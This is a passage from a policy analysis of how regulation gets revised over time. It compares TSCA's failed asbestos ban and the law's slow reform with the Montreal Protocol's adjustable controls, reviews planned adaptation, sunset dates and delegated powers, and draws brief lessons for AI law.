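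However, a real outbreak does not always prepare a country for the next one. South Korea had only a few cases of SARS, another coronavirus disease, and no deaths in 2003, and it was still unprepared for MERS. Hallett found that Britain's mild experience of swine flu in 2009 gave it a false sense of security, which fits the studies of people who mistake a near miss for a success. The United States learned from the same pandemic that it lacked tests for new diseases. Congress revised the emergency law in 2013, but according to Kim the revision mainly strengthened the existing system for distributing medicines. By contrast, South Korea's failure with MERS was too serious to dismiss, and its reforms were aimed at the weaknesses that failure had exposed.

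Governments can give an exercise some of the consequences of a real outbreak, so that they don't have to wait for people to die before they learn. Hallett recommended a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, followed by a public report within three months and, within six, a plan that names who will do what. The government said it would aim to publish findings within three months but that a report on a major exercise might take up to a year, according to Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*.

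## The Toxic Substances Control Act and the Montreal Protocol

South Korea rewrote its laws soon after MERS exposed their faults, but the United States took 25 years to repair the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976, a chemicals law whose main defect was widely known. During the same period, governments repeatedly tightened the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer. Both were written while the science was still uncertain, but only the treaty included a practical way to revise its terms.

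### A law that favoured existing chemicals

TSCA gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) authority over most industrial chemicals. A company that wanted to make a new one had to notify EPA 90 days in advance and could usually go ahead unless EPA objected. But about 62,000 substances were already in use when EPA began these reviews in 1979, and companies could keep selling them without review.

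EPA could still restrict an existing chemical, but it had to prove its case:

1. It needed a reasonable basis for concluding that the chemical posed an "unreasonable risk", which meant weighing the harm against the chemical's benefits and the cost of restricting it.
2. It had to choose the least burdensome measure that would protect people adequately.
3. If someone challenged the rule, EPA had to show "substantial evidence" for it, a stricter test than courts normally applied to such rules.

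EPA also had difficulty getting evidence. Before it could make a company test a chemical, it generally had to show that the chemical might be dangerous or that large amounts were reaching people or the environment. It therefore often needed some data on a chemical before it could require more. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that EPA had required tests for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 substances and had restricted only five existing chemicals or groups of chemicals.

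The exemption for existing chemicals was understandable, since no agency could have reviewed 62,000 substances at once. But it gave them an advantage over new and possibly safer ones. The EU's exemption for AI systems already on sale could have a similar effect.

### The asbestos ruling

The EPA started work on asbestos in 1979. After reviewing over a hundred studies, it concluded that asbestos could cause cancer at any level of exposure, and in 1989 it banned almost all asbestos products in three stages. It expected the ban to save 202 lives, or 148 after discounting future benefits, and to cost $450 million to $800 million. That is roughly $2 million to $5 million per life saved.

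Companies challenged the ban in the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, which set most of it aside in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991). The court accepted that EPA could use TSCA against a danger found in many industries, but it objected mainly that EPA had compared a total ban only with no further regulation. It wanted EPA to start with the mildest option, work out its costs and benefits, and move to a stricter one only if the milder ones would not be enough.

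The judges also criticised EPA's analysis of particular products. By EPA's figures, banning asbestos pipe would save about three lives over 13 years, at a cost of $43 million to $76 million per life. The judges found that EPA had not properly assessed the substitutes, even though it conceded that making one of them, PVC pipe, might carry a similar cancer risk. They also found that it had neglected evidence that asbestos-free replacement brakes might work badly in older cars and cause fatal accidents.

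Much of this was fair, and a narrower ban might have survived. Brakes and similar products accounted for nearly three quarters of the deaths EPA hoped to prevent, and the judges were impressed by its work on them. But the estimated costs per life saved were probably too high, because they left out everyone saved after the first 13 years, and asbestos diseases can take decades to appear. The judges called that period unreasonably short but used the resulting figures against the ban anyway.

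EPA had to calculate in advance what every milder measure would achieve. This way of starting with the mildest option differed from incremental regulation because EPA could not simply try a mild measure first. The agency had already spent ten years on one substance.

### Why Congress took 25 years

Ignorance of TSCA's weaknesses cannot explain the delay. The court ruled on 18 October 1991, and a week later environmentalists were saying that the decision proved the law inadequate, according to a headline that Nakayama (1992) cites.

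The law's wording was the original obstacle, and the ruling made it harder to overcome. The Fifth Circuit is only one of several regional appeals courts, but TSCA let companies challenge a rule in those courts as well as in Washington. EPA therefore had to expect opponents of its next ban to return to the court that had rejected the last one.

EPA also seems to have lost confidence. The court had returned the ban for reconsideration and left room for a better-prepared one, but EPA did not try again. Rothschild (2024), in the *Harvard Environmental Law Review*, writes that people long considered the law a "dead letter" because EPA stopped using it to prohibit chemicals after 1991. Latham & Watkins' *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition* reports that the ruling led EPA to give this power a low priority. That was a sensible use of limited staff in any one year, but over 25 years it probably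 meant that few officials knew how to build the case for a ban.

Chemical manufacturers had little reason to ask for a stricter law while the old one restricted them so lightly. TSCA's core powers had no expiry date to force Congress to reconsider them. Pressure over asbestos also eased, because its use fell steeply as injured workers sued the manufacturers.

The chemical industry's position changed after 2005, the year Senator Frank Lautenberg introduced a reform bill. In 2006 the EU adopted a law that made companies supply safety data on their chemicals, and several US states began restricting chemicals one by one. In 2009 the main industry association accepted that TSCA needed modernising. Congress passed a reform in 2016, with large majorities from both parties, and the new law limited how far states could regulate chemicals on their own.

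The legal standard caused the first defeat, but regulation stalled more generally because EPA retreated. Industry interests best explain why Congress took so long to fix the law, though the evidence is mostly timing: reform became possible only once the old law was inconvenient for manufacturers too. AI companies that face several different state laws now have a similar reason to want a federal one.

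### What the reform left in place

The 2016 reform removed the requirement to choose the least burdensome measure. EPA now had to decide, without considering costs, whether a risk was unreasonable, and it had to evaluate existing chemicals by fixed deadlines. It could also order tests more easily.

In March 2024 EPA banned several uses of chrysotile, a common type of asbestos, 35 years after its first attempt. Industry groups challenged the ban as too strict, and unions and health organisations challenged it as too weak. In *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA* (2026), the Fifth Circuit dismissed all the challenges on 19 November because none of the groups had proved that it had the right to sue. The ban remains in force, but the court did not decide whether it was lawful.

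But in September another panel of the same court struck down EPA's 2024 rule on methylene chloride, a toxic solvent, according to National Law Review's *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review and Vacates Methylene Chloride* (2026). The judges found that EPA lacked substantial evidence and had treated almost any risk as unreasonable. Congress had kept the substantial-evidence and unreasonable-risk tests from the 1976 law, so part of the old obstacle remained after the reform.

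Other problems were new. In 2020, under President Trump, EPA assessed 53 uses of the solvent separately and found six of them acceptable. Under President Biden, it replaced these findings with a single finding for the whole chemical and stopped assuming that workers wore protective equipment. The court rejected both changes. An agency may reverse itself after an election because it has learned something, but it still has to convince judges that the evidence justified the change.

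EPA still lacks enough staff and money, even under the better statute. National Law Review's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that the agency is falling further behind its deadlines and that a court has ordered it to finish ten evaluations by the end of 2026.

### A treaty that governments could tighten

The Montreal Protocol began with modest targets. It called for halving the use of five chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), found in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam, and also covered three halons, which put out fires. Scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985 but had not established its cause when governments adopted the treaty in September 1987. About a year later, the evidence against CFCs was much stronger, and it was clear that halving their use would not be enough.

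| Meeting | CFCs in wealthier countries | Other substances |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Freeze at the 1986 level from mid-1989, a 20 per cent cut from mid-1993 and a 50 per cent cut from mid-1998 | Freeze on halons from 1992 |
| London, 1990 | Complete phase-out by 2000 | Phase-out of halons and carbon tetrachloride by 2000, and of methyl chloroform by 2005 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Complete phase-out by 1996 | Phase-out of halons by 1994 and of the two solvents by 1996; first limits on HCFCs and methyl bromide |

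Three parts of the treaty made this possible. Article 6 requires governments to reassess the controls at least every four years, using reports from panels of independent experts. The panels cover ozone science, the environmental effects of ozone loss, and the technology and economics of replacing the chemicals. The technology and economics panel includes engineers from the affected industries, who know which substitutes work.

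Article 2 lets governments tighten the limits on a substance the treaty already covers through an "adjustment". If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can decide, subject to further conditions on which countries support it. The adjustment binds every member six months after formal notification, including any that voted against it, and no parliament has to ratify it. Adding a new substance still requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. In London, governments used an adjustment to phase out CFCs and an amendment to add the two solvents.

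The third part, a fund for poorer countries, dates from the London meeting. These countries already had ten extra years to meet the original targets, but China and India had stayed out of the treaty. The fund offered to pay the additional cost of switching to other chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

Some of the substitutes, hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), do not damage the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016, governments meeting in Kigali agreed to reduce them too, by about 80 per cent by 2047. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), a briefing from the treaty's administrative office, reports that almost all members have met their first HFC targets. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023.

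Governments used the ozone treaty's experts, fund and reporting system against global warming, which supports the preparatory strategy's claim that capacity built for one problem can help with another. As with South Korea's laboratories, the two tasks were similar, because the same industry had to change the gases in the same kinds of equipment. Governments also treated substitutes differently from the Fifth Circuit, replacing the worst chemicals first and dealing with the replacements' faults later. This was reasonable because they could return to the issue, whereas the judges were reviewing a single, final ban.

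The treaty has not become self-sustaining. In November 2026 governments agreed on $695 million for the fund for 2027 to 2029, including $335 million left over from earlier years, according to the Ozone Secretariat. That is 28 per cent less than the record $965 million for the previous three years (KT Press, *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions*, 2026) and little more than half the $1.23 billion that the treaty's technology and economics panel considered the minimum (allAfrica, *Rwanda*).

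### Cheap substitutes and few producers

A rival explanation is that the ozone problem was so easy that almost any treaty would have worked. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, the US company DuPont, could expect to profit from patented replacements. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in 2007 that the United States stood to gain so much from reducing CFCs, at so little cost, that it would have benefited even if it had acted alone.

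TSCA provides some evidence for this explanation. The law failed against asbestos, but it worked well in 1978, when EPA used it to ban CFCs from most aerosol cans. Manufacturers had good, cheap substitutes for those cans, such as pump sprays and other gases.

However, CFCs were much harder to replace in refrigerators and air conditioners, and nobody was selling a suitable substitute on a large scale in 1987. DuPont had largely given up its search for one around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed it in 1986 as negotiations progressed. The treaty gave companies confidence that they could sell what they developed. Cheap substitutes were therefore partly a result of regulation.

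The asbestos case also shows that having substitutes is not enough to secure a ban. By 1991 nearly all new American vehicles had asbestos-free disc brakes, and the judges thought a ban on asbestos brakes for new vehicles looked reasonable. They still rejected it because EPA had not examined the milder options. Low costs probably explain why governments were willing to tighten the Montreal Protocol, and the treaty's procedures help explain how they could do so within three years.

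The comparison is limited because EPA had to deal with tens of thousands of chemicals in unrelated industries, while the treaty covered a small group with similar uses. AI resembles the CFC case in that a handful of companies build the most advanced models, but there is no harmless replacement for the abilities that make a model dangerous.

### How rare planned revision is

McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, looked for US programmes that deliberately keep their rules up to date. They counted a programme as "planned adaptation" only if it committed in advance to reconsidering a rule from the beginning and collected new evidence for that purpose. Of the 32 initiatives they examined, five qualified, covering air pollution, aviation safety, the monitoring of approved drugs, and nutrition standards for people and for animals.

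More than half of the 32 failed to qualify because there was no sign that anyone had carried them out or changed any significant rule. Six of these were promises to review an agency's rules every two, three or five years. Other agencies changed rules without gathering evidence, or gathered evidence without changing rules. The highway safety agency published a series of studies on its past rules, but its staff knew of no rule revised as a result. The 32 also included reviews under TSCA, which did not qualify.

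McCray and colleagues found their cases by asking lawyers and officials for likely examples, so the share of all federal rules that adapt well is presumably much lower than one in six.

They offer several reasons why planned adaptation is rare. Officials may find it hard to enforce a rule they might soon relax, and they fear looking weak if they change their minds. Reviews also take money from a small budget for writing new rules. Companies may prefer a poor but stable rule to one that upsets their business plans, while campaign groups may fear having to fight the same well-funded opponents every few years. As a result, nobody lobbies hard for regular reviews. In the main examples, Congress or another outside body had imposed or proposed the reviews.

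The air pollution programme is the most complete of the five. Since 1980, Congress has required EPA to review its health standards for common pollutants every five years. EPA scientists summarise the latest research, outside experts check the summary, and other officials then decide whether to change the standard. Congress also paid for a ten-year research programme on airborne particles to inform the coming reviews. EPA first limited all suspended particles, then those smaller than 10 micrometres, and later added a limit for those smaller than 2.5, as studies showed that small particles did the most damage.

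These reviews changed both the limit and what EPA measured. Critics of compute thresholds would like AI regulators to be able to do the same. The reviews also led EPA to relax some standards, so regular review need not make rules ever stricter. IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2018) reports on a conference that applied regular review to self-driving cars, synthetic biology and personalised medicine.

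### Review clauses, sunset dates and delegated powers

Review clauses were best at keeping rules open to change when outsiders could enforce them and someone had to collect the evidence. EPA repeatedly missed its five-year deadlines, and it began several reviews of air standards only after opponents sued. Without a legal deadline, those reviews might have ended up like the six promises that nobody could confirm. California's SB 53 meets only one of these two conditions, because legislators can ignore the yearly recommendations.

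How much certainty companies lose depends on when a rule can change. Suppose a company buys equipment that takes five years to pay for itself, and there is an even chance that the rule will change within ten years. If the rule can change only at a review after five years, the company is sure to recover its money. If it can change at any time, with the same probability each year, there is a 29 per cent chance that it will change before the company has recovered its money. A fixed schedule therefore protects investment, but it makes officials wait if they discover a serious danger in the second year. An AI law could allow emergency changes between reviews, though this would remove some of that protection.

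A sunset date goes further, because a provision expires unless legislators renew it. EPA's power to charge chemical companies fees was due to expire on 30 September 2026. The Environmental Law Institute's *TSCA Legislative Action in 2026* (2026) describes how the deadline led to hearings and proposals in both houses for wider changes to TSCA. But Bloomberg Law's *Lawmakers, Witness Clash Over Draft Bill Revising Chemicals Law* (2026) reported that Republicans and Democrats disagreed sharply over the House proposal. According to National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026), Congress extended the fees only until 11 December and postponed the wider changes.

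The sunset date led legislators to discuss the law, but they did not reach agreement. Meanwhile, EPA did not know how much money it would have, and anyone who wanted to weaken TSCA could demand concessions in return for renewing the fees. A Senate draft would extend the fees for 20 years, according to Bloomberg Law's *Senate Releases Draft Bill Overhauling EPA New Chemicals Program* (2026). That would make EPA's income more secure but remove an occasion for Congress to review the law.

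Sunset dates are safer for provisions whose expiry would do the public little harm. Under the 2016 reform, a company's claim that information is confidential generally lasts ten years, and the first claims began to expire in 2026. If the company does not justify an extension, the information loses its protection. AI laws could put a similar time limit on confidentiality claims in safety reports, which would be much less risky than letting an incident-reporting duty or a testing institute's budget expire.

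Delegated powers, which let an agency or a meeting of governments change a rule without new legislation, are usually the quickest way to update regulation. The Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure is an unusually strong example, and the European Commission has a more limited power over parts of the AI Act. But companies subject to such powers cannot rely on the figures in the original text, and a country may have to obey a limit it opposed. The protocol reduced the uncertainty for companies by setting phase-out dates several years ahead. It also restricted adjustments to substances already on its list, so a company making something else knew that governments would need an amendment to regulate its product.

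TSCA also gave EPA broad powers, including the power to ban a chemical, but EPA could rarely prove enough to use them. Legislators who let an AI agency update a threshold or stop a release also have to decide how much evidence it needs to do so. A demanding standard protects companies from arbitrary decisions, but if it requires evidence that only the companies hold, the agency also needs the power to obtain that evidence before it has proved the danger.
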